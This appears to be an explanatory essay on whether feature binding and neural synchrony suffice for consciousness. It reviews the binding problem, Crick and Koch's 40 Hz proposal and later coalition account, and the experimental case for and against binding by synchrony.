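# Does Feature Binding Suffice for Consciousness on Synchrony Theories?

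## What do feature binding and neural synchrony mean?

According to synchrony theories of consciousness, synchronous firing among neurons is a condition for conscious experience, a mark of it, or its basis. These theories grew out of research on vision. Different neurons respond to an object's colour, shape, motion and place, and from 1981 onwards several researchers proposed that the brain tracks which features belong together by making the neurons for those features fire at the same time. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, proposed that this timing is also related to which objects a person consciously sees. If they are right, a further question is whether joining an object's features, by timing or in any other way, is enough to make a person conscious of the object.

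Feature binding means representing which features belong to the same object. Neural synchrony means neurons firing at nearly the same moments, or oscillating with a stable relation between their cycles. People often treat the two as the same because of a disputed hypothesis that the brain binds features through synchrony.

### A red square beside a green circle

The binding problem is the problem of representing which features go together. It arises in a simple visual system with four detectors, one each for red, green, square and circle, that respond to their features anywhere in view. A red square beside a green circle activates all four detectors, and so does a green square beside a red circle. The scenes differ only in which color goes with which shape. The detectors' activity is the same for both, so no later stage that depends on them could recover the difference.

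In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, von der Malsburg retells an example from Frank Rosenblatt, an early builder of neural networks. One neuron responds to a triangle, one to a square, one to anything in the upper half of the visual field, and one to anything in the lower half. Suppose an output neuron fires whenever the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. It will correctly detect a square at the top, but it will also fire when a triangle is at the top and a square is at the bottom, because then all four neurons are active. Von der Malsburg calls this fusing of several objects into one indistinct whole the "superposition catastrophe".

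People make the same mistake when they have too little time. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) describes a classic experiment in which Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed participants a row of coloured letters between two digits. Participants had to report the digits first, then the letters. Sometimes they registered the colours and letters correctly but combined them wrongly, reporting, for example, a brown T after seeing a blue T and a brown R.

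Giving every combination of features its own detector would take too many detectors. With ten colours, ten shapes, ten directions of motion and a hundred places, separate detectors for each feature come to 130, while one detector per combination comes to 100,000, and real scenes vary in many more ways than these four. Location can link some features without such detectors. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, point out that the early visual areas are laid out as maps of the visual field, so a colour and an orientation at one spot already share a location. They think the hard case is binding the parts of an object across space, especially when something else partly covers it. Location also helps less at higher levels, where neurons respond to a shape over large parts of the visual field and so carry less information about where it is.

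### Inborn, overlearned and ad hoc binding

Crick and Koch distinguished three kinds of binding, and only one of them needs anything as exotic as synchrony.

Some binding is inborn. A neuron that responds to a line at a certain angle in effect binds a set of points into a line, and genes and early development determine its inputs. Other binding is overlearned. After years of reading, the brain binds the strokes of a familiar letter because the neurons that respond to them have become strongly connected. Crick and Koch expected both kinds to have a large but limited capacity.

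Ad hoc binding is the rapid, temporary binding of a new combination of features. The neurons involved mostly lack strong connections to each other, and the range of possible combinations is almost unlimited, though the brain may manage only a few at once. With repetition, an ad hoc binding can become an overlearned one. At Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik's vision-science symposium, *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (2026), Peter Tse and colleagues gave the example of a stop sign, whose red color and octagonal shape people come to treat as a unit. They also said that, with practice, people can search for a target defined only by a conjunction of features nearly as fast as they can search for a single feature.

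Researchers dispute how much ad hoc binding ordinary vision needs. Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue in *Beyond binding* that the binding problem may be an artefact of theory. On their view, researchers assumed that separate brain areas handle colour, shape and motion, and so had to explain how the brain recombines them, but most visual neurons respond to several features at once and represent patterns that tend to occur together in nature. After Pieter Roelfsema and Thomas Serre objected, Scholte and de Haan (2026), in a second paper titled *Beyond binding*, allowed that explicit binding is necessary when natural regularities fail, as with camouflage or clutter, or when a task requires judging which features belong together. That concession covers the red square, since nothing in nature makes squares red. There is also some evidence that a brain region can carry information about several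 features without binding them. In the symposium that Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik organised, JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu reported that they could decode both colour and form from brain scans of nearly every region along the human pathway for object vision, but that these regions generally did not encode which colour went with which form.

So the binding problem is probably narrower than it looked in 1990. It has not gone away.

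### How timing could record what goes with what

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) complained that conventional brain theory had "no way to express relations between active cells". Timing can express them. To represent a red square and a green circle, the red and square detectors can fire together, alternating with the green and circle detectors. To represent a green square and a red circle, green can fire with square and red with circle. The same four detectors are active in both cases and can fire equally often, but different pairs fire together.

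As Shadlen and Movshon describe the idea, each neuron then carries two signals. Its firing rate indicates how well the stimulus suits it, and its timing is a "tag" for the object the feature belongs to. The scheme needs no new neurons or connections, and a neuron can switch groups from one moment to the next. But the groups have to take turns, and von der Malsburg conceded that only a few can fit into the fraction of a second in which people usually react. He suggested that the brain might use timing as a stopgap in novel situations and build faster, dedicated circuits for whatever proves useful.

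Shadlen and Movshon argue that synchrony could only signal the result of binding. Some other process must first determine that the red belongs to the square, which in a cluttered scene may require knowledge of surfaces, hidden edges and what objects are like. They add that if a further neuron fires only when input from "red" and "square" coincides, that neuron is a red-square detector, which synchrony was supposed to make unnecessary. If they are right, a theory that ties consciousness to synchrony ties it to a signal that binding has already occurred, and would have to explain why that signal should matter more to consciousness than the binding process itself.

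Roelfsema goes further and denies that the brain uses this label at all. On his account, the neurons for an attended object raise their firing rates together in many brain areas, and this increase binds the object's features, one object at a time. Some of his evidence comes from monkeys that had to trace one curve with their attention while ignoring another. In the primary visual cortex, firing rates rose along the traced curve, but synchrony between two neurons was about as strong when they responded to different curves as when they responded to the same one. One monkey showed no synchrony at all. These results suggest that a brain can group the parts of an object without synchrony, though they come from one task and one brain area and can't rule out binding by synchrony elsewhere.

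### Phase and the order parameter

When a population of neurons oscillates, its activity rises and falls in a repeating cycle. Its phase is the point it has reached in that cycle, which can be written as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. At 40 cycles a second, a full cycle takes 25 milliseconds, so two neurons a quarter-cycle apart fire about 6 milliseconds apart. Oscillations of roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second make up the gamma band, which most synchrony theorists have studied.

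A standard measure of how closely a set of oscillating units agree in phase is the order parameter R:

R = |(1/N) Σ exp(iθ_j)|

Here N is the number of units and θ_j is the phase of unit j. The term exp(iθ_j) is an arrow of length one that points in the direction θ_j, like the hand of a clock. The formula averages all the arrows, and R is the length of the average arrow. With two units there are three cases worth working through:

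- In phase: both arrows point the same way, so their average is also of length one, and R = 1.
- A quarter-cycle apart: the arrows are at right angles, say (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length √0.5, so R is about 0.71.
- Opposite: the arrows cancel, and R = 0.

A high R can occur by chance. Two units with unrelated phases have an average R of about 0.64, so a single reading from one pair is weak evidence of synchrony, and researchers need many units or many cycles. R can also be low when units are synchronous in the wider sense. Two units that always stay exactly half a cycle apart have R = 0 at every moment, but their phase relation is stable.

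In the example of the red square and the green circle, suppose the red and square detectors are at phase 0 and the green and circle detectors are half a cycle later. R is then 1 within each pair and 0 across all four. If all four detectors fell into step, R across them would rise to 1, but their timing would no longer show which color belonged to which shape. Binding by synchrony therefore needs some neurons to be in step and others to be out of step, and more synchrony overall does not mean more binding. According to *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* (Gallotto, Sack and colleagues, 2017), the strength of an oscillation recorded from outside the skull depends on how many cells fire, how often they fire and how closely in step they are. An experiment that finds "increased gamma" therefore doesn't show, on that evidence alone, that any features have been bound.

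### Awareness and the state of consciousness

"Conscious" also has two relevant senses. Awareness is being conscious of a particular content, such as a red square. The state of consciousness is whether and how far a creature is conscious at all, as in waking, deep sleep or anaesthesia. Someone can be wide awake and still not be aware of a red square in front of them. Some conditions are hard to classify. Crick and Koch thought consciousness was probably absent in deep, dreamless sleep and under deep anaesthesia, and present in a limited form in dreams, but they suspected that the brain might be partly conscious under light anaesthesia.

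A condition is necessary for awareness if awareness never occurs without it, and sufficient if awareness always occurs with it. Crick and Koch illustrated the difference with certain midbrain structures that must be active for a person to be conscious. Placing consciousness there, they wrote, is a little like thinking that the characteristic part of a television set is its electrical supply.

A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of neural events sufficient for a particular conscious experience. To look for one, experimenters may show an image so faint that people see it on about half the trials, then compare brain activity between trials with and without awareness. Gallotto and colleagues warn that a difference between these trials could be a prerequisite of the experience, its substrate, or its consequence. Synchrony that appears only when people see the image could be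 any of these.

The participants in such experiments are awake, so the results indicate at best what suffices for awareness in a brain that is already in a conscious state. It is a much stronger claim that the same events would suffice in an anaesthetised brain, or in something that has never been conscious.

### Three claims about what suffices

The question of whether binding suffices for consciousness can mean at least three things:

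1. Binding suffices. Anything that binds an object's features, by whatever mechanism, is aware of the object.
2. Synchrony suffices. Wherever neurons fire in step in the right way, there is awareness, whether or not the synchrony binds features.
3. Synchronous binding suffices. There is awareness wherever synchrony is what binds the features.

Synchronous binding is both a kind of binding and a kind of synchrony. So if either binding or synchrony suffices for consciousness, synchronous binding does too, and a case of synchronous binding without consciousness would refute all three sufficiency claims. But synchronous binding could suffice even if neither binding nor synchrony does on its own, and arguments in this area often go wrong by overlooking this.

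An object that a person is unaware of, but whose features the brain has paired correctly, would refute the claim that binding suffices. If the claim covers inborn binding, there is already evidence against it. Crick and Koch cite recordings in which neurons in a cat's visual cortex responded in broadly the same way in deep sleep as in waking, so the binding of points into lines apparently goes on when the cat is probably not conscious. The version worth testing concerns ad hoc binding, and evidence against it has to show that the brain paired the features. For example, an unseen red square with a green circle has to affect people differently from an unseen green square with a red circle. Quicker responses to red things and to square things after an unseen red square wouldn't be enough, since separate detectors for colour and shape could produce them. At the 2026 symposium, Seda Karakose-Akbiyik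 and Alfonso Caramazza described a patient, DH, whose brain damage causes neglect, a failure to notice things on one side. DH can report the colour, orientation and location of shapes on the left half of objects while being unaware of the shapes themselves. This would count against the claim if DH also gets the pairings right when several shapes of different colours are present.

The claim that synchrony suffices for consciousness fails if the relevant synchrony occurs without awareness. Gallotto and colleagues note that gamma activity can persist or even increase under anaesthesia and during seizures, which seems to count against the claim. A defender can reply that the claim was always about synchrony between distant areas, not strong oscillations within one, or can restrict it to brains that are already in a conscious state. The restriction is coherent, but it leaves the conscious state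 itself unexplained.

The claim that synchronous binding suffices for consciousness is much harder to test. A counterexample would be a single case in which synchrony binds features without awareness. Synchrony under anaesthesia doesn't qualify if nobody has shown that it binds anything, and unconscious binding doesn't qualify if it results from increased firing rates. The two results can't be combined into a counterexample, because they come from different cases. To show that synchrony does the binding, an experimenter would need something like a way to disturb the timing of the neurons without changing their firing rates, and would have to find that this disrupts the binding.

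If Roelfsema is right that synchrony never binds features in the brain, then no brain could be a counterexample to the claim or a case that confirms it. The claim would matter only for systems that do bind features by synchrony, such as artificial networks built to do so.

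## How did synchrony go from binding features to marking awareness?

Von der Malsburg's 1981 proposal was about how the brain represents objects. An experiment on cats later led many neuroscientists to take synchrony seriously. In 1990, Crick and Koch made a proposal about which objects people are aware of, linking binding to awareness through attention and short-term memory. Their argument depends on the claim that synchrony binds features, which researchers still dispute.

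### Correlated firing in theory and in cats

The abstract of von der Malsburg's 1981 paper doesn't mention consciousness. His theory was that synapses, the connections between neurons, can switch rapidly between conducting and non-conducting states, depending on whether the signals of the cells they connect are correlated. Cells representing parts of the same object would fire in a correlated way and so form a temporary network, while connections useless at that moment would shut down. He also thought this switching was the basis of short-term memory, so his theory already linked binding to memory. When Crick and Koch wrote, nobody had observed synapses changing in quite this way.

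In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues reported that many neurons in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats responded to a moving bar of light by firing rhythmically, at roughly 40 to 60 cycles a second. Neurons some distance apart could do so with no measurable lag. In the most striking comparison, which Shadlen and Movshon describe, the researchers recorded at two sites about 7 millimetres apart and varied the stimulus. The correlation between the sites was strongest when one long bar swept across the parts of the visual field that both sites responded to, weaker with two separate bars, and weakest when the two bars moved in opposite directions.

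This impressed people because synchrony varied with whether the neurons were responding to one object or two. That was the main difference between the conditions, since each group of neurons always had a moving bar in its own part of the visual field.

However, the experiment was about joining parts of a contour. It didn't test whether neurons for red fire in synchrony with neurons for square, the kind of binding Crick and Koch cared about most. A long straight bar is arguably closer to their example of inborn binding, in which the visual system joins points into a line.

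### Crick and Koch's argument

Crick and Koch started from a fact about anatomy. The macaque cortex has perhaps two dozen visual areas, and nobody had found one whose neurons correspond to everything the animal sees. People nevertheless seem to see a single coherent scene. Crick and Koch inferred that neurons in many areas must cooperate in some kind of global activity, and they hypothesised that "this global activity corresponds to visual awareness". They then tried to work out what the activity is. Their argument can be put as four premises:

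1. Attention selects one object at a time.
2. Synchronous oscillations at around 40 Hz bind the features of the selected object.
3. Objects whose features the brain has bound in this way enter working memory, the limited store that holds information for a few seconds so that it can be used.
4. Awareness goes with attention and working memory.

If all four premises are true, synchrony among the neurons that represent an object should accompany awareness of that object. Crick and Koch didn't number their premises, and they supported some much better than others.

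The claim about attention had the most support. Psychologists already described attention as a spotlight that moves from place to place, possibly about every 60 milliseconds, which is faster than the eyes can move. Other researchers had found that attention changes the responses of neurons in several areas of the macaque cortex. Crick and Koch sketched a mechanism in which a map of the visual field would register how much each location differs from its neighbours in colour, motion or depth, and the most conspicuous location would be selected. Feedback, perhaps through the thalamus, a deep brain structure connected to most of the cortex, would then set off or synchronise oscillations at the matching locations in the areas for colour, shape and motion. They said that nobody yet knew how the selection works.

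Crick and Koch based their case for binding by synchrony on von der Malsburg's theory, the cat recordings, and reports of correlated activity between the first and second visual areas. They also argued that synchrony would be useful because spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) have a larger effect on a receiving neuron if they arrive together. A mathematical analysis had shown that oscillating neurons can lock into phase very quickly if they share a central feedback unit, but much more slowly if signals must pass along chains of neurons. This led Crick and Koch to suggest the thalamus, or a thin sheet of cells under the cortex called the claustrum, as a coordinator.

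They acknowledged that only some of the active neurons in the visual cortex oscillate, and that the brain would have to work out which neurons should oscillate together, which they called "probably not an easy task". They had already noticed the problem that Shadlen and Movshon would raise nine years later, that synchrony could only signal the result of binding. Their questions for future experiments even included whether the oscillations are mainly correlated with objects.

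Crick and Koch postulated the step from binding to working memory. They supposed that the brain automatically and briefly remembers some or all of the properties at an attended location. They thought the oscillations themselves might activate working memory, and called this a very attractive possibility "with no experimental support". It was attractive partly because it might explain why attention can handle only a few objects at once, if only a few distinct oscillations can coexist.

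Later evidence for a link between oscillations and memory is suggestive at best. Roelfsema describes a study that recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while monkeys remembered two items. The researchers could decode the items about 7% more accurately at the best phase of the gamma oscillation than at the worst, and the best phases for the two items were about 5 milliseconds apart. But at every phase they could decode both items with more than 90% of the maximum accuracy. This small effect of phase on decoding is far from showing that oscillations produced the memory.

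Crick and Koch drew on psychology and on patients with brain damage to link memory with awareness. Philip Johnson-Laird and Ray Jackendoff had put consciousness at different levels of the brain's processing, but both connected it closely with working memory and with a serial process resembling attention. Some patients can't form new long-term memories of events yet otherwise appear fully conscious. But Crick and Koch knew of no report of a conscious person who had lost every form of short-term memory.

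This is some evidence that consciousness requires short-term memory, but not that people are conscious of everything their short-term memory holds. Crick and Koch seem to have doubted that people are. They discussed a memory experiment in which some of a monkey's neurons kept firing long after the stimulus had gone. They wrote that such firing might not need to be oscillatory, since people can remember a task well enough without being vividly conscious of it all the time.

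### Working awareness and fleeting awareness

Crick and Koch called the awareness that results from attention, synchrony and working memory "working awareness". They saw an obvious problem with it, which was that people aware only of the object attention had just bound should have a kind of tunnel vision, seeing that object in vivid detail and nothing else. But ordinary visual experience seems much richer.

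So Crick and Koch proposed, "very tentatively", that there is also "fleeting awareness". It depends on iconic memory, a visual store that holds a great deal of information but loses it within about half a second. Iconic memory mostly stores simple features, such as orientation and movement, though it may also store more complex ones, such as familiar words. Attention can then select some of these for further processing. They warned that fleeting awareness would be hard to study because it is so brief, and that it might not exist.

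They expected fleeting awareness to contain only features that the brain binds through inborn or overlearned connections, without ad hoc binding. On this view, someone who glances at a red square and a green circle might be briefly aware of red, green, a square and a circle before the brain has worked out which colour goes with which shape. The proposal allows for such an experience, though whether it is possible is debatable. So even in 1990, ad hoc binding was a condition for only one kind of awareness, and so was synchrony, insofar as its role is ad hoc binding.

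A lack of ad hoc binding therefore can't show that a person is unaware. People who can't say which colour went with which shape may lack working awareness of the objects but still have fleeting awareness of their features.

### Did they claim that synchrony suffices?

Crick and Koch never state in the 1990 paper that synchrony suffices for awareness. The closest they come is the hypothesis that global activity "corresponds to" awareness, in a sentence that mentions neither synchrony nor oscillations. They conclude that visual awareness needs a running short-term memory and a way of imposing temporary unity on the relevant neurons, which attention may assist. The unity that synchrony provides is only one of these requirements. They describe the whole theory as "a program for research rather than a detailed model".

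A stronger claim follows if their premises hold without exception. If synchronous binding of an attended object always puts the object into working memory, and people are always aware of what working memory holds, then in a normal waking brain such binding would always lead to awareness of the object. But synchrony would suffice only in the way that flipping a switch suffices to turn on a lamp in a house with working wiring. Nothing would follow about synchrony in a system without attention or working memory. The premise that people are aware of everything in working memory also doesn't fit well with their remark about remembering a task.

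Crick and Koch's closing pages don't add a sufficiency claim either. They suggest that consciousness seems mysterious mainly because the brain can handle a very large amount of information coherently at one moment and switch rapidly between objects, with the help of very brief memories. They expect much of the mystery to disappear once people can build machines with complex, rapidly changing, highly parallel activity and understand their behavior in detail. They don't say that such machines would be conscious or would need synchrony.

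### The case against binding by synchrony

The argument also depends on synchrony binding features. Before Shadlen and Movshon's 1999 review, Golledge, Hilgetag and Tovée had already written in *Information processing* that synchronous firing had seemed an attractive solution to the binding problem, but that new results and theoretical insights cast doubt on its role.

Shadlen and Movshon revisited the comparison between one long bar and two short ones. They pointed out that the 1989 paper reported the effect in only two cases, out of a much larger number of recordings. They also thought the effect had a more ordinary explanation. Earlier work had shown that correlations between neurons in the visual cortex weaken with distance. A long bar also activates the neurons between the two recording sites, which could strengthen the correlation by filling the gap. The weak correlation for bars moving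 in opposite directions might have come from differences in the time course of the responses. Finally, many ordinary objects have edges that differ in orientation or motion. If synchrony binds objects, it should link these edges, but the correlation was reduced or absent under those conditions.

They also question whether a neuron could detect the signal. Suppose a neuron receives input from ten others, each firing ten times a second at random moments, for a total of 100 spikes a second. In the 5 milliseconds after any one spike, the average number of further spikes is 0.5, and the chance of three or more is about 1.4%. Four spikes will therefore arrive within 5 milliseconds by chance only about once a second. A neuron that fires only when four spikes arrive that close together would be a decent detector of synchrony.

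Cortical neurons have between 3,000 and 10,000 synapses. Shadlen and Movshon estimate that a neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it emits. At a ratio of 300 to one, a neuron that fires ten times a second receives about 15 excitatory spikes every 5 milliseconds. Nearly every spike therefore coincides with others, and the neuron has no obvious way to distinguish the coincidences that mean two features belong together.

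A defender could shorten the time window. Von der Malsburg originally suggested about 3 milliseconds. But Shadlen and Movshon knew of no evidence that cortical neurons can detect coincidences at a scale of about a millisecond, and most experimenters reported synchrony with a precision of only 10 to 20 milliseconds. A defender could also suppose that a much larger share of a neuron's inputs fire together, so they stand out from the background. But then the neuron is just responding to a set of inputs that its wiring has already selected, so the wiring has done the binding.

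Shadlen and Movshon were also unimpressed that oscillations could keep only a few groups apart. If synchrony is precise to 5 or 10 milliseconds, a 25-millisecond cycle has room for two to five groups. Crick and Koch had counted such a limit in favour of their theory, because attention is limited too. Whether it is a strength or a weakness depends on how many objects the brain binds at once. Laboratories also disagreed about how common the oscillations are, which is harder to explain away. Singer's group and some others found them in about half of their recordings, while most other groups found them at 2% to 5% of sites. Widely separated neurons hardly ever synchronised without oscillations, so if the lower figures are right, such synchrony is rare.

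### Direct tests and replies

Lamme and Spekreijse (1998), in *Neuronal synchrony does not represent texture segregation*, reported one of the most direct tests of whether synchrony binds the parts of a figure. They showed monkeys textured scenes in which a figure stood out from a background, and recorded from pairs of sites in the primary visual cortex. If synchrony does bind the parts, two sites responding to the figure should be more synchronous than a pair with one site responding to the figure and one to the background. Most commonly, the two kinds of pair were equally synchronous.

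Shadlen and Movshon welcomed this result but pointed out its limits. Lamme and Spekreijse didn't check whether synchrony changed when the monkeys made mistakes. The correlations they measured were also so spread out in time that they may have reflected slow shared changes in firing rather than synchrony of individual spikes. If so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that those correlations did the binding, but it may not have fairly tested precise synchrony.

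Andreas Kreiter and Singer, who supported binding by synchrony, used recordings from awake monkeys to answer the worry that synchrony in the cats was a product of anaesthesia. Neurons in a motion area of the cortex were more strongly correlated when a single bar activated them than when two bars with different orientations did. But these neurons responded to overlapping parts of the visual field, so the result couldn't show that synchrony joins the distant parts of an object. Shadlen and Movshon added that many neurons in this area combine signals from edges of different orientations to detect how a whole pattern is moving. This is a simple form of binding, and in Kreiter and Singer's recordings it occurred with less synchrony.

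A later study of cats, which Roelfsema cites as evidence for the hypothesis, found more synchrony between neurons responding to features of the same surface than between neurons responding to different surfaces. This finding is more relevant to objects than a comparison of bars is, but it is still a correlation and doesn't show that synchrony bound the features.

Other researchers tried to influence binding by changing the timing of what people saw. Several teams found that people group parts of a display that change at the same moment, even when nothing else distinguishes them. Shadlen and Movshon suggest a simpler explanation than binding by synchrony, which is that changing together is one more cue that things belong together, like having the same colour. They cite another experiment in which people had to pick out regions of a display by the orientation of its lines, and varying the relative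 timing of the lines had no detectable effect. If the brain used fine timing to label objects, misleading timing should have interfered with the task, unless the brain can separate timing that comes from the stimulus from timing it generates itself.

Shadlen and Movshon accepted that the right experiment might not yet have been done, and they proposed one. A monkey would see several overlapping arrows, one of them briefly highlighted, and would have to look at the other end of that arrow. Researchers would compare the synchrony between two neurons when both responded to the same arrow and when each responded to a different one, and would check whether synchrony predicted the monkey's mistakes.

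Roelfsema's curve-tracing experiment came close to this design, since the monkeys' eye movements showed which parts they had grouped. He and his colleagues found that synchrony was about equal within and between curves, and they found no gamma synchrony at all. The correlations they did find were weak, with coefficients of around 0.01, and were spread over about 100 milliseconds. They could even design stimuli for which grouping was accompanied by less synchrony. The monkeys grouped the curves correctly without gamma synchrony, so this kind of grouping doesn't need it, at least in the primary visual cortex. That conclusion holds even if, as a defender might say, we can't learn what gamma synchrony does from an experiment in which it was absent.

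### Enhanced firing as the alternative

Before he became an opponent, Roelfsema co-authored a 1997 study with Singer and others that supported a link between synchrony and perception. *Solutions for the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 1998) still reviewed evidence for both synchrony and increased firing rates as labels for the features of an object. By 2023 he had concluded that only increased firing rates serve as these labels.

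Distance is one of his main reasons. Gamma synchrony falls to zero between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, yet in the human primary visual cortex, the neurons that respond to a single animal's head and legs can be centimetres apart. Synchrony between brain areas is also weak. In one study, spikes in the second visual area lagged those in the first by about 3 milliseconds, roughly the time the signal takes to travel. Such delays would add up over several stages, so the neurons responding to one object would not fire in synchrony.

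He also cites a test of Crick and Koch's assumption that synchronous spikes are more effective. Mark Histed and John Maunsell used light to activate neurons in the visual cortex of mice. A strong 3-millisecond pulse caused a synchronous burst of spikes, and a weak 100-millisecond pulse caused about the same number of spikes over a longer time. The mice detected both equally well. This suggests that later stages of the brain can add up spikes over 100 milliseconds without much loss. The result isn't decisive, because the light pulses don't activate neurons the way seeing does, and detecting a pulse is much simpler than binding.

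The positive evidence is that attention raises firing rates in most, perhaps all, cortical regions, and that the increase spreads from one part of an attended object to the next. The spread follows the cues people use to group things, such as similar colours and connected edges. Researchers also tested whether the late part of the response matters by silencing the primary visual cortex of mice just after its first response. The mice could still detect a striped patch on a plain grey background, but they could no longer pick out a figure from a textured background.

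This is good evidence that separating a figure from its background depends on later activity in the primary visual cortex. It is weaker evidence that firing rates matter and timing doesn't, because silencing neurons also abolishes any synchrony among them. Roelfsema's case for rates rests more on the failure to find synchrony where binding occurs, and on the many places where increased firing follows the boundaries of objects.

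Researchers still disagree about whether synchrony binds features. In Medical Xpress' *How does our brain create a coherent image* (2023), Roelfsema complained that many scientists still believe it does, although, he said, researchers have known for years that this is wrong. Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, still present binding by synchrony as a theory with experimental and computational support, and cite Roelfsema, and Shadlen and Movshon, for an alternative. On the evidence here, synchrony is probably not the brain's general mechanism for binding, but it may play some local role in grouping.

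### What is left if synchrony does not bind

Much of Crick and Koch's argument holds without synchrony. Attention could still select an object and working memory could still hold it, and the evidence connecting them with awareness never depended on oscillations. Enhanced firing could bind the object's features instead. Roelfsema proposes that the spread of enhanced firing through an object's representation may help the brain make the object available to many of its systems at once, which some theories identify with conscious access. On such a view, binding still contributes to awareness, but spike timing has no special role.

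Crick and Koch expected synchrony to mark awareness because they thought it bound the features of attended objects. Without that role, they lose this reason, and synchrony's main remaining role in their theory is to activate working memory, which they had no experimental evidence that it does. They withdrew the 40 Hz proposal in 2003. A theorist who wants to keep synchrony has to show that it does something else that awareness requires, or find that it accompanies awareness even when binding stays the same.

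## What do synchrony theories require besides binding?

None of the main synchrony theories holds that binding an object's features is enough to make someone conscious of it. Each adds a further condition. The neurons may have to win a competition, for example, or working memory may have to be able to use what they represent, or the synchrony may have to extend across much of the cortex. One theory assumes that all matter has some experience. These additions usually explain more about consciousness than the binding does.

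### Competing coalitions

In 2003 Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer thought synchronised firing, such as the 40 Hz oscillations, was sufficient for the neural correlate of consciousness. They had not quite made that claim in 1990, but Singer's colleague Andreas Engel had read them that way. In *Time, Assemblies, and Consciousness*, he attributed to them an "implicit assumption" that attention, synchrony and the transfer of information to working memory were together sufficient for awareness.

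Crick and Koch's new account was about coalitions, which are temporary groups of neurons that excite one another, directly or indirectly, and compete with other such groups. The winning coalition sustains itself for a while, and the person is conscious of what it represents. They compared this to an election, in which the early, unconscious processing is like the primaries, and attention is like the journalists and pollsters who try to draw voters towards certain issues. Unlike in most elections, more than one coalition can win at a time.

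The members of a coalition are "essential nodes", small patches of cortex that are each needed for one aspect of what a person perceives. The neurons in a node represent their feature explicitly, which roughly means that one further layer of simple units could detect it from their activity. For example, a single layer could recognise a face from activity in the relevant part of the temporal cortex, but not from activity in the retina. Damage to a node can take away a person's experience of colour or motion, or their ability to recognise faces, while leaving the rest of their vision intact. But a node can't produce consciousness by itself. If its output were blocked, its neurons could keep firing normally with very little effect.

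Crick and Koch thought that a node's activity must also cross some threshold and stay above it for a time. They didn't know what is special about activity above the threshold. It might be a sustained high firing rate, firing in bursts, synchrony, or which neurons are firing. They speculated that the correlate of consciousness might consist of relatively few neurons. They thought the most likely candidates were cells at the back of the cortex, where most sensory areas are, that exchange signals with frontal regions that do more than control movement.

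In this account, synchrony probably helps a new coalition compete, since synchronous spikes may affect other neurons more strongly without any increase in the firing rate. A coalition might not need synchrony if it has no serious rivals, or if it has already won, at least for a while. So people could be aware of something without any synchrony among the neurons that represent it, and synchrony could help a coalition that goes on to lose.

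Crick and Koch thought synchrony might not occur when there was little competition, as with a single bar in an otherwise empty field. The 1989 cat recordings fit this badly, because synchrony in the best-known comparison was strongest with one long bar. The cats were anaesthetised, so perhaps no coalition was competing for awareness, but then that synchrony must have had some other cause. The new role is also harder to test than the old one. Failing to find synchrony during awareness no longer counts for much against the theory, because the competition may have been weak or already over.

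In Crick and Koch's new account, binding is almost a by-product of nodes forming coalitions. Inborn and overlearned binding are already built into the nodes. Ad hoc binding requires several nodes to act together, and an object's features are bound because their nodes belong to the same coalition. Crick and Koch thought this largely solved the classical binding problem. Attention is needed only when two objects compete for the same nodes.

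On this view, binding is necessary for awareness of a whole object, because one coalition has to include the nodes for all the object's features. But binding can't be sufficient, because if membership in a coalition binds features, a losing coalition has bound its features too. A coalition for a red square could form, with the colour and shape correctly paired, and lose to one for a green circle. The view therefore also needs the premise that people are conscious of whatever the winning coalition represents.

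Crick and Koch also asked what gives a coalition's firing its meaning for the brain. Their answer was a "penumbra" of other neurons that the coalition influences. These neurons carry past associations, expected consequences and possible actions. A coalition that represents a hammer, for instance, is likely to affect plans for hammering. The penumbra isn't conscious, but without it the firing would apparently have no meaning.

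### Synchrony as a gate

Engel, Singer and their colleagues gave synchrony a larger role. Engel took from Crick and Koch three prerequisites for awareness: attention, working memory and "structured representation", the ability to form coherent contents and track how they are related. He assumed that all three depend heavily on binding in the sensory systems, and proposed synchrony as the mechanism for that binding. In this scheme, firing rates represent features and synchrony represents the relations between them.

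Engel, Fries and colleagues (1999), in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?*, described synchrony as a gate. Synchrony binds an object's features and also selects them, because synchronous spikes influence later stages more than other activity does. They thought awareness requires this selection, and concluded that synchrony "may be one of the necessary conditions" for awareness. Their main evidence was an experiment with cats whose two eyes saw conflicting patterns.

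They also rejected the label "40-Hz thesis" because neurons can fire in synchrony without oscillating, and in their view synchrony is what matters. But they accepted that perceptual selection tends to go with gamma oscillations, perhaps because gamma is well suited to setting up long-range synchrony.

The gating theory reverses the order of attention and binding in the 1990 argument. Crick and Koch held that attention selects a location and then triggers the synchrony that binds the features there. Engel and colleagues held that the brain must bind features and separate objects before attention can select among them. If they are right, binding should often occur without attention and, presumably, without awareness. On the 1990 theory, ad hoc binding occurs only with attention, so it would hardly ever occur without awareness. Evidence of ad hoc binding without awareness would therefore be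 a problem for the 1990 theory, but we should expect it if the gating theory is right.

The philosopher Ian Gold objected that everything people consciously perceive is already bound, so an experiment on perception can't show whether synchrony matters for consciousness or only for binding. Engel and colleagues agreed that conscious perception requires binding, arguing that it always involves awareness of relations between things. But they thought binding isn't sufficient for consciousness, because some patients with brain damage seem to bind features they aren't aware of.

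Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels denied that binding is even necessary for consciousness. They proposed that each specialised area of the visual system produces a separate "microconsciousness", such as an awareness of colour or of motion, and that binding only joins these afterwards. Part of their evidence was that people can perceive an object's colour and its motion at slightly different times. Engel and colleagues replied that only a whole person or animal can meaningfully be called conscious. This reply is more a claim about how to use the word "conscious" than evidence against the proposal, and it leaves open the possibility that a whole person could be aware of a colour before the brain has bound it to a shape. Crick and Koch allowed for something similar in their idea of fleeting awareness.

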